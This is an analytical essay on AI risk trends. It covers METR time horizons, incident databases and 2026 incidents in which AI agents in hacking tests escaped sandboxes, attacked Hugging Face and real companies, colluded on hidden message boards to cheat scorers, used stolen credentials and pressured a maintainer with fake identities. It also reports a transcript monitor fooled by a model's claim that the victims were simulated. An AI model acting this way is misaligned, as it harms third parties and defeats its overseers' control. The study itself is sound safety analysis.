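The parameter β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. With that β, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 60% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon completes 70%. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so doubling the horizon from 16 to 32 hours adds only about three successes. METR had measured human times for only five of those tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

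Improving a model's record can also lower its estimated time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that giving Opus 4.6 credit for every task shorter than 15 minutes lowers its estimated 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer flattens to account for failures on easy tasks. Using only METR's private tasks lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that difference comes from a handful of public tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

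Errors that affect all models equally would matter less for a trend, and METR (2026) notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the horizon estimates themselves. But the comparisons are still rough. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

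### The same model at 11, 71 or 270 hours

Changing the tasks can change the trend even when the models stay the same. METR's January revision raised its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times the older model's on the old tasks (four doublings) and 59 times on the new ones (nearly six). The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new tasks better overall, so the new figure is probably closer to the truth, but the drop is not evidence that progress sped up.

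A larger problem appeared in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of its 50% horizon depended on what to do with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
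| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The gap between the first and last rows is at least 4.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the 89-day rate. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That is a sensible way to judge a single model, but an analyst cannot then count the judgement as new evidence that the trend continued.

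Measured ability also depends on the test budget. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task to keep its results comparable over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In a separate experiment with up to 100 million tokens, AISI found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. If an evaluator raised the budget from one year to the next, ability would appear to jump. But attackers can use more tokens than AISI allows, so a fixed budget makes the trend easier to measure but can understate the current danger.

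*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also complicates these tests. The model can behave better than it would in real use, or hide some of its ability. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation.

Suppose a developer estimates a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous model would misbehave in 60% of the tests it did not recognise, and a safe one in 5% of all tests. If a dangerous model would recognise none of the tests, one test without misbehaviour lowers the estimate to 2.2%. If it would recognise half of them and behave well in those, it would misbehave in 30% of tests overall, and the same result lowers the estimate only to 3.7%.

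For this reason, METR took some comfort from misbehaviour that was open enough for OpenAI to catch and report. It warned that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. A falling count of precursors would then be ambiguous, as it was at the NRC when the screening rules kept changing.

### The case for each reading

The best evidence that Mythos Preview was on trend comes from outside cybersecurity. AISI calculated that METR's 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024 without Mythos Preview, and every 4.0 months with it. A sharp jump in capability would have shortened the doubling time much more, unless the test was too easy to measure the jump.

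Epoch's Capabilities Index avoids some of this problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one score. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, likewise described Mythos as "not actually far off trend".

However, AISI's earlier estimate did not depend on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Both new models were above the trend, and they came from different companies, which makes an error specific to one developer less likely. But both took the same test, so its faults could have affected both results, which makes them weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

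The two readings may also be compatible. AISI tests a narrow set of hacking skills, which could have jumped while general software ability stayed on trend. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvement, which makes this explanation less convincing. If AISI is right, hacking scores should mostly rise and fall with scores on other tests. Alternatively, METR's test may have been too close to saturation to show a jump that AISI's could still detect.

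The spring results could hardly distinguish an isolated jump from a steeper trend, because both lead to high scores at first, but results from later models can. Suppose a model lands two doublings above the old trend line six months after the pace of progress may have changed. Models released six months after that should still be about two doublings above the line if it was an isolated jump, but about four above if the trend is steeper.

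The first substantial evidence of this kind came in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used unpublished data from the company, including scores for unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated that the overall pace had about doubled, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

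The unreleased models matter most here. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that public models alone could support a single step at Mythos with no other change of pace. He argues that this explanation fails once the internal models are included. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, puts their number at three and describes a line that becomes about twice as steep from around October 2025. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.)

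This makes a steeper trend more likely, at least at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also acknowledged that the index measures tasks with easily verified answers and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The 95% interval is also too narrow if anyone chose October 2025 as the turning point after looking at the scores.

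METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Capabilities were still growing and becoming harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

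### When a result on trend means more danger

The danger can grow even when results are on trend, as with the rising count of blocked attempts in the first section. Suppose the hazard rate doubles each time the time horizon doubles, which is an untested assumption made up for this example. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a developer should then multiply its hazard estimate by 5.9 every year, even if no result is surprising. A model one doubling above the trend would double the estimate again. Keeping the same estimate all year because every score was on trend would therefore be a larger error than planning for the trend and missing the jump.

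Smooth progress can also produce sudden changes in what a model can do from start to finish. AISI runs simulated attacks on small company networks, and one of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. If a model must complete every step and has the same chance at each, small gains in reliability have large effects:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
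| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

A newer version of Mythos Preview completed this attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. In this simple model, those results correspond to success rates of 98.4% and 96.3% per step. An evaluator who tracked only completed attacks would see no successes for a long time and then a sudden jump, even if reliability per step had been improving steadily.

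OpenAI's cyber ratings also change only when a model crosses a threshold. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, and in September GPT-6 Astra became the first model it rated "Critical", the level above. The move to "Critical" is good evidence of how dangerous OpenAI considered its newest model, but weak evidence about whether progress had sped up. Models on a steady trend would also cross both thresholds eventually, and nobody knows how many doublings lie between them. The precautionary rating may also have come before any model truly reached "High".

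The increase in real hazard with each doubling is much less certain. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate the length of task that models can handle in real work. He reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. If attacks are as messy as other real work, the hazard may also grow more slowly than the test scores.

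AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there shows that a model can carry out the steps of an attack, but not how often it would get past defenders. The real intrusions later in 2026 gave more direct evidence of the latter. AISI is now building simulations with active defences, which would let it measure part of the escalation probability as well as the attacker's skill.

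## Rising counts in AI incident databases

Incident databases collect harms that have happened or nearly happened, unlike tests, which measure what a model could do. Anyone can submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports about the same event into one entry. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%.

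Entry numbers give a more recent count. They ran from 1153, the first for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*), to 1618, the last for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). That makes 466 new entries in twelve months, with quarterly totals of 101, 108, 109 and 148. Editors often add old events, so the increase in the last quarter may reflect more work by the editors rather than more accidents.

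The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a second database that uses language models to sort news stories. Its monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The AI Incident Database records about that many incidents in a year. Part of the gap comes from double counting. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD data for cases from 2025 in which chatbots contributed to self-harm. They found 77 matches, but only three distinct cases after removing duplicates and general articles about the problem.

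### How a count can double while harm per use falls

The number of recorded incidents is a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = harm per use × amount of use × share of harms recorded

The first is the hazard rate, the second is exposure, and a change in the third is a detection change. With invented figures, the count can double like this:

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
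| Harms per million uses | 20 | 12 | × 0.6 |
| Uses | 10 million | 25 million | × 2.5 |
| Harms | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Share recorded | 25% | 33% | × 1.33 |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 100 | × 2 |

In this case, a developer should lower its hazard rate by 40% but expect 50% more harms in total. The same doubling in recorded incidents could equally come from a system that had become twice as dangerous, with no change in use or reporting. The 55% rise in 2025 means that harm per use rose only if the combined growth in use and in the share of harms recorded was below 55%.

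The share of harms that a database records can change quickly because each harm has to pass several filters. Mengesha and colleagues list six: someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, make a record and report it, and then whoever runs the database must pick up the report and judge that it fits the definition. If half of the harms that reach each filter pass it, 1.6% end up in the database. If 60% pass each one, 4.7% do, and the count triples even though the number of harms is the same.

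Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Media attention can also fall if journalists tire of a familiar harm. The OECD says on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this share measures harm per use no better than the incident count does, because it also falls when newspapers print more stories about AI companies' profits.

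### A check against California's crash reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare a database built from news reports with a fuller record. California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, used those reports to test whether the AI Incident Database can show how a risk is developing.

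They borrowed the idea of phases from epidemiology, where officials must act before they have reliable case counts. A type of AI incident can be in one of six phases:

1. *No evidenced occurrence*: nobody has recorded a case.
2. *Rare occurrence*: cases are sporadic, with a very low rate per use.
3. *Rapid expansion and unmitigated*: incidents are growing faster than use.
4. *Endemic and unmitigated*: the rate has settled at a high level.
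5. *Endemic and mitigated*: incidents continue at a lower rate and do less harm.
6. *Rare and mitigated*: controls keep incidents infrequent and mild.

Abraham and colleagues used a simple rule to assign each month to a phase based on the level of incidents and their recent trend. They applied it separately to the database and to the state's collision reports. The two sets of phases matched in 15.3% of 85 months, though the dates given for the comparison, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74 months.

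Some agreement would happen by luck, and *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that. To find the agreement expected by chance, an analyst multiplies the shares of months that the two records assign to a given phase, then adds up the products for all phases. Here the total is 9.7%, so

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa here is 0.062, so knowing the phase in the database would hardly change an estimate of the phase in the state's record. The likelihood ratio of the database's entry is therefore close to 1.

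Sparse data explain much of the low agreement. The database had no self-driving incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the rule puts all such months in the first phase. The state's record is never in that phase, because companies reported at least one collision every month, so the two records disagreed in all 46 months. Even perfect agreement in the other 39 months would have given a kappa of only 0.40. The records agreed in 13 of those 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. The two records also cover different events, since journalists seldom write about minor damage such as a scraped bumper.

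Abraham and colleagues then used a change-point method to find dates when the level of incidents shifted. It found five in the state's data and three in the database, but only two of the dates matched. The shifts in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023 appeared only in the state's data.

Abraham and colleagues recovered some of what the method had missed by reading the articles behind the counts. They set aside Tesla incidents, because a human driver was supervising, and looked at where and when companies had started or stopped operating. An incident in June 2022 suggested that Cruise had joined Waymo in running a large fleet in California. In October 2023, a Cruise car struck and dragged a pedestrian, and this incident marked Cruise's exit. The period of highest risk in the state's data falls roughly between these two events.

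Abraham and colleagues conclude that expert reading can find boundaries that statistics miss. That is plausible, but they already had the state's data and appear to have done the reading themselves. A stronger test would give the articles to experts who had not seen that data. The dates also mark changes in how many cars were on the road, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, not in how dangerous each car was.

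Abraham and colleagues' second case, deepfakes, has no official record to check against. They analysed 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025, adjusting the counts for Google searches and for the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The adjusted series shifted upwards in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months, although raw counts surged only in 2023. The shift still appeared when they changed the settings in many ways, but every version used GitHub popularity, which is a weak guide to how many deepfakes people make. Labelling the phases also required judgement. The full six-phase rule classified the later period as "mitigated", but they changed this to "unmitigated" because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level.

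### Forecasting from a bend in 2021

Recorded incidents began to climb faster around 2021, and a forecaster can build this into a *Poisson regression*, which models the logarithm of the expected yearly count:

log(expected count) = a + b × year + c × max(0, year − 2021)

The last term is zero until 2021 and then grows by c each year. If b is 0.1 and c is 0.3, the count grows by 11% a year until 2021 and 49% a year after that. At the later rate, 362 incidents in 2025 would become about 2,700 in 2030.

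Such a forecast could help the database plan how many editors it needs. But the incident count is the product of harm per use, the amount of use, and the share of incidents recorded, so the bend alone can't tell us which of these started to grow faster. One possible cause is the database itself, which Sean McGregor introduced in a 2021 conference paper.

The formula also cannot represent a single jump. If new volunteers doubled the share of incidents recorded in one year, the count would jump once and then grow at its old rate, but the regression would treat part of that jump as permanently faster growth. A forecaster who chose 2021 as the break year after looking at the counts also needs to correct for that search, as with trend breaks in AI test scores.

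The margin of error may also be too small. It is based on a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, but Abraham and colleagues found variances 12 to 14 times the mean in both of their cases. If yearly totals vary that much, the true margin is about three and a half times as wide.

### Miles and conversations as denominators

Abraham and colleagues divided self-driving incidents by miles driven between December 2020 and November 2024 and found that the rate fell while the raw count stayed flat. They concluded that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, accounted for the incidents. The evidence for a fall is weak, because a trend at least that strong would appear 27% of the time if the rate had not changed. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk at a US government workshop, McGregor used self-driving cars as his example of a technology that is spreading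 while becoming safer per mile. Abraham and colleagues' figures are compatible with that claim but do not establish it.

Mileage can grow quickly. Waymo announced 100 million fully autonomous miles in July 2025 and more than 200 million in February 2026, in posts that Mengesha and colleagues cite. At a constant crash rate per mile, Waymo would have had about as many crashes in those seven months as in all the years before.

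A crash rate per mile can still mislead if the kind of driving changes. Suppose a fleet has four crashes per million miles in cities and one on motorways. If it moves from driving only in cities to splitting its miles equally between the two, its overall rate falls from 4 to 2.5 even though the cars are no safer. Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead, because people leave many minor crashes unreported while the companies must report theirs.

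For most AI products, nobody outside the developer knows the amount of use. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate it for conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a harm whenever the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
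| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

The number of entries rose sixfold while harm per conversation nearly halved. Under the three-part formula, the share of harms recorded must have grown 3.6-fold. But half of the 2025 entries were safety tests or general accounts, and counting only individual cases lowers that increase to 1.8-fold.

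The fall in harm per conversation depends heavily on OpenAI's own figures. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying an estimated number of conversations by the proportion of poor responses, so dividing harm by use leaves only that proportion. They took it from OpenAI's assessment of how successive ChatGPT models handled difficult conversations and applied it to every company's chatbots. They gave a weight of only 59% to the conclusion that use was growing while harm per use fell, and 10% to both rising. They could not classify the remaining 31.6%.

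### Making the counts more useful

Analysts can correct for *reporting lag*, the time between an event and its appearance in the database. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that counts for past years continue to change. The delay for self-driving incidents averaged 170 days, but on the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted, half of all reports arrive within 17 days, 59% within 30, 74% within 90 and 88% within a year. If the database has six incidents from about 90 days ago, the eventual total from that time should therefore be about 6 / 0.74, or eight.

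This correction, called *nowcasting*, cannot recover incidents that nobody reports. The delays also differ greatly between types of incident and can change over time. The median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day.

Mandatory reporting would raise the share of incidents recorded and keep it steadier, as it does for self-driving cars in California. Existing laws on AI more generally are much narrower. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Mengesha and colleagues add that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in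 2027, requires public disclosure of the reports. The EU AI Act covers more developers but does not require anyone to combine or publish the reports.

A new reporting rule changes how many incidents are detected, so its first year should begin a new baseline. The same is true when a developer searches its old logs for incidents, as happened after the AI agent intrusions of 2026. Regulators would also need to collect data on how much AI systems are used, in a unit such as conversations or agent runs. Usage data would help less with deliberate misuse, because attackers do not report their failed attempts. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

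Another option is to track only a fixed class of events so serious that people would report them in any year. Gomez and colleagues base this approach on World Health Organization rules that require countries to report every case of smallpox. For AI, the events they would track include stolen model weights, help with weapons of mass destruction and a developer losing control of a model. If nearly all such events are reported every year, a rise in the count per use should reflect a real rise in danger.

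Severe events are rare, so counts of them are noisy. If a class went from four events one year to eight the next with no change in use, a rise at least that large would happen 19% of the time even if the underlying rate had stayed the same. How often AI's involvement is recognized can also change within a class. A death is unlikely to go unrecorded, but investigators may only recently have begun to ask whether the person had been talking to a chatbot.

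For common harms that rarely make the news, developers can sample their own data instead of relying on reports. Gomez and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which looked for signs that the model could seriously undermine a user's judgement or control over their own life. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 showed severe potential for this, but the proportion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Because this is a proportion of conversations and not a count of reports, more use or press coverage cannot by itself explain the rise, but a change in who uses Claude, or for what, could.

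## The AI agent intrusions of 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each disclosed that AI agents had targeted real people or organisations during tests of the agents' hacking ability. Investigators have read the agents' logs closely, so these cases are much better documented than most entries in an incident database. But there are only a few of them, and people disagreed sharply about how much they should change estimates of the danger.

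### What happened

The largest attack was on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with each agent in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One agent decided that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up an unauthorised message board. More than 50 agents posted on the board within hours, and about 1,200 used such a board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat.

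One of the agents worked out a way into Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI later said that its agents had also used exposed credentials during the attack to enter four accounts on four other services, according to an update quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*.

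OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records, and by the next day it had found three more intrusions, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the outside company that supplied the exercises, had left the connection open.

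- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.
- An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In September Anthropic reported a fourth intrusion, which had happened in January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the exercise but couldn't, and eventually broke into someone else's machine.

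AISI had disclosed its own case on 4 August. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news aggregator, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

### Seven hundred agents, one attack

Seven hundred agents attacking a company sounds like overwhelming evidence that such agents are dangerous. It would be if each had decided to attack independently, but these agents mostly shared a model and all had access to the same board. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the ones actually made. For n agents, where any two behave alike with correlation ρ, it is

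effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,200 agents, the formula gives:

| Correlation between agents | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 |

The effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a million agents would count as only about ten independent ones. Nobody has published the correlation for the Hugging Face agents, but it must have been high. Greenblatt reports that hundreds of them were using one agent's method within hours.

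It makes more sense to treat the Hugging Face attack as one event that spread, like an earthquake that triggers others. The expected number of attacking agents is then the rate of attacks multiplied by the average number of agents in each. The attack adds one event to the data on the rate, and it is surprising evidence about the average number of agents. A developer that had assumed a rogue agent would act alone should now expect much more damage from each attack, even if its estimate of the rate has barely changed.

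Anthropic's cases include a smaller cluster. Its four intrusions involved seven runs, because four runs of the same exercise attacked the same company. And since Irregular supplied all the exercises and the same kind of misconfiguration exposed all of them, the four intrusions aren't fully independent either. How much this matters depends on which of two probabilities the developer wants to estimate:

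P(intrusion) = P(connection left open) × P(agent attacks a real system | connection open)

The four intrusions provide little more evidence about the first factor than a single observation would, as with the repeated breaker failures at Salem. They provide more evidence about the second, because four different models faced three or four different exercises, although one company trained all the models. Repairing the misconfiguration lowers only the first factor. The Hugging Face agents had no open connection to exploit and escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, so careful configuration alone would not have stopped them.

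Incident databases can inflate a cluster further by counting the same incidents twice. In July, the OECD's monitor recorded Anthropic's first three intrusions as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026). It appears to have recorded the same intrusions again in September, when Anthropic announced changes to its safety procedures, as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

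### What the 141,006 runs were

Anthropic found its first three intrusions by reviewing 141,006 test runs. That is about 2 per 100,000 runs, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 6. This rate is only useful if an intrusion could have happened in all of those runs.

The 141,006 are hacking-test runs in which internet access was possible, and an unknown number of them actually had it. In July Anthropic called them runs in which Claude could have obtained access, and in September it said that it had believed this to be possible. It also says that most of its hacking tests have no connection to the internet. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* uses stronger wording, "believed to involve internet access", which suggests that the runs did involve it. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar complains that the company had not said what period,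 models or kinds of test the number covers (Casar, 2026).

This makes 2 in 100,000 a poor guide to how Claude behaves when it can reach the internet. If only 1,000 of the runs had a live connection, the rate among those was 3 in 1,000, and if only 100 did, it was 3 in 100. The fourth intrusion can't simply be added to the numerator, because it came from a set of transcripts that the first search missed.

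Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four intrusions and nothing else as severe. That is one intrusion per 120 million transcripts, a rate about 2,600 times lower than in the first search. The rate fell because most of the transcripts in the larger scan came from runs in which an intrusion was very unlikely or impossible, not because Claude had become safer.

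The wider scan is still a useful check for missed cases. It caught all four known intrusions, which implies with 95% confidence that it catches at least 47% of cases like them. Even at 47%, if there had been five further intrusions, the scan would have had only a 4% chance of missing them all. This calculation assumes that unknown intrusions are as easy to spot as the known ones, which may be too optimistic, since somebody had already spotted the known ones.

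### Why AISI's rate was thousands of times higher

AISI's 10 runs out of 122 is a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. That rate is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's 2 in 100,000. Part of the gap arises because AISI's figure counts runs and Anthropic's counts intrusions. Anthropic's three intrusions involved six runs, so comparing runs with runs lowers the factor to about 1,900.

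The biggest remaining difference is probably access. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, while most of Anthropic's runs may have had no connection. AISI also counted any unauthorised action, whereas Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations. Suppose that 1 in 100 of Anthropic's runs had a live connection, and that 1 in 20 runs with an unauthorised action led to a break-in. AISI's rate would then imply

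8.2% × 0.01 × 0.05 = 4.1 per 100,000

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to 4.3 per 100,000. Both fractions are invented, so this shows only that the two organisations could have seen the same behaviour. The mix of models may also have differed.

Neither rate applies directly to agents in ordinary use. Customers' agents often have internet access, as AISI's did, but few customers ask for a cyberattack. Both sets of tests also ran without the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's released models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that hacking tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour, because they reward persistence and developers run them many thousands of times.

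A developer could estimate how often agents will cross boundaries in ordinary use by multiplying the share of tasks that an agent can complete only by crossing a boundary, the chance that it tries to cross, and the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. Anthropic has some evidence about the second factor. In simulated programming tasks of this kind, unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. If one task in 10,000 were like this, agents tried to cross in 15% of them, and safeguards missed a tenth of the attempts, there would be 1.5 successful crossings per million tasks. The figures for task frequency and missed attempts are invented, and Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in deployment.

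The evidence about safeguards is thin. Anthropic ran the transcripts of its first three intrusions through the classifiers that ship with a released model, Claude Fable 5, and found that the classifiers would have blocked all three. With only three cases, this result shows, with 95% confidence, only that the classifiers stop at least 37% of such intrusions. A second safeguard, which checks the actions of Anthropic's programming agent, would have stopped two of the three. A third, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the safeguard to treat the victims as simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning, the safeguard flagged about 50%.

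Simulated tests can also overstate how dangerous a model is. In a mock version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, but only when it had written, correctly, that the systems, or at least the people involved, were fake. Evaluation awareness usually makes a model look safer in tests than it is, but it would have the opposite effect on a model that treats simulation as an excuse for harm. This offers little reassurance, because in the real intrusions two models mistook the real internet for a simulation.

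### When the intrusions happened and when anyone looked

By date of disclosure, 2026 looks like six quiet months followed by a burst. The dates of the events themselves are more spread out:

| Event | Happened | Noticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by an early Opus 4.6 | January | August | September |
| Earliest of Anthropic's other three intrusions | April | July | July |
| OpenAI agents' unauthorised message boards | From May | Late May | August |
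| Attack on Hugging Face | July | July | July |

The burst of reported intrusions was largely due to a change in detection. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the fact. Two of the three companies in Anthropic's July disclosure had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. According to Casar, a team at OpenAI had seen the agents' unauthorised communication in May, but nobody escalated it.

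A gamma prior shows how much of an update can come from better detection. Suppose a developer's prior is equivalent to having seen half an intrusion in 50,000 runs, a mean of 1 per 100,000. It then completes 141,006 runs without hearing of any intrusion. If it assumes that it would have heard of every one, its estimate falls to 0.26 per 100,000. If it realises that it would have heard of only one in twenty, the runs are equivalent to about 7,000 with perfect detection, and its estimate is 0.88 per 100,000.

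A full review then finds three intrusions, and both estimates become 3.5 / 191,006, or 1.8 per 100,000. The estimate rises by a factor of 7 for the overconfident developer and 2.1 for the realistic one. Most of the overconfident developer's increase comes from correcting its earlier mistake of treating the absence of known intrusions as evidence of safety.

OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's nine days later, which explains the timing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned clients that two disclosures so close together "do not establish an industry pattern". I think that is right about the timing, but what Anthropic found is still evidence, because its search could have found nothing. If 80% of developers would find an intrusion when the problem is widespread, and 10% would when it is peculiar to OpenAI, finding one favours a widespread problem by a likelihood ratio of 8.

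Some commentators had treated a lack of warning signs as evidence of lower risk. Astral Codex Ten quotes Fiora Starlight, who thought OpenAI was unusually prone to such failures, partly because Anthropic had produced no warning sign on the same level. At least two of the intrusions by Anthropic's agents had already happened. Starlight may still be right that Anthropic's incidents were less severe, since its agents acted alone and never tried to hide what they had done.

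There is also evidence that the hazard itself changed, at least from one model to another. In the mock hacking exercise, severe harm occurred in 21% of runs for Opus 4.6, 22% for Opus 4.7, 39% for Opus 4.8 and 82% for Mythos 5, then in about 30% for each of the two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 looks more like a separate regime than part of a steady trend, and Anthropic offers a partial explanation.

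Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with practice tasks that rewarded it for stopping at a legitimate obstacle and one without them. Before release, the version without the tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests. This was an early warning, but the difference was too small to distinguish from the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the practice tasks a mistake.

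Longer runs may also have raised the hazard. Each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the Opus 4.7 transcript that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its practice target before it found the real company. A test that ended after 1,000 actions would have recorded no intrusion. As agents work longer, hours or actions become a better measure of exposure than the number of runs.

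### How far to update

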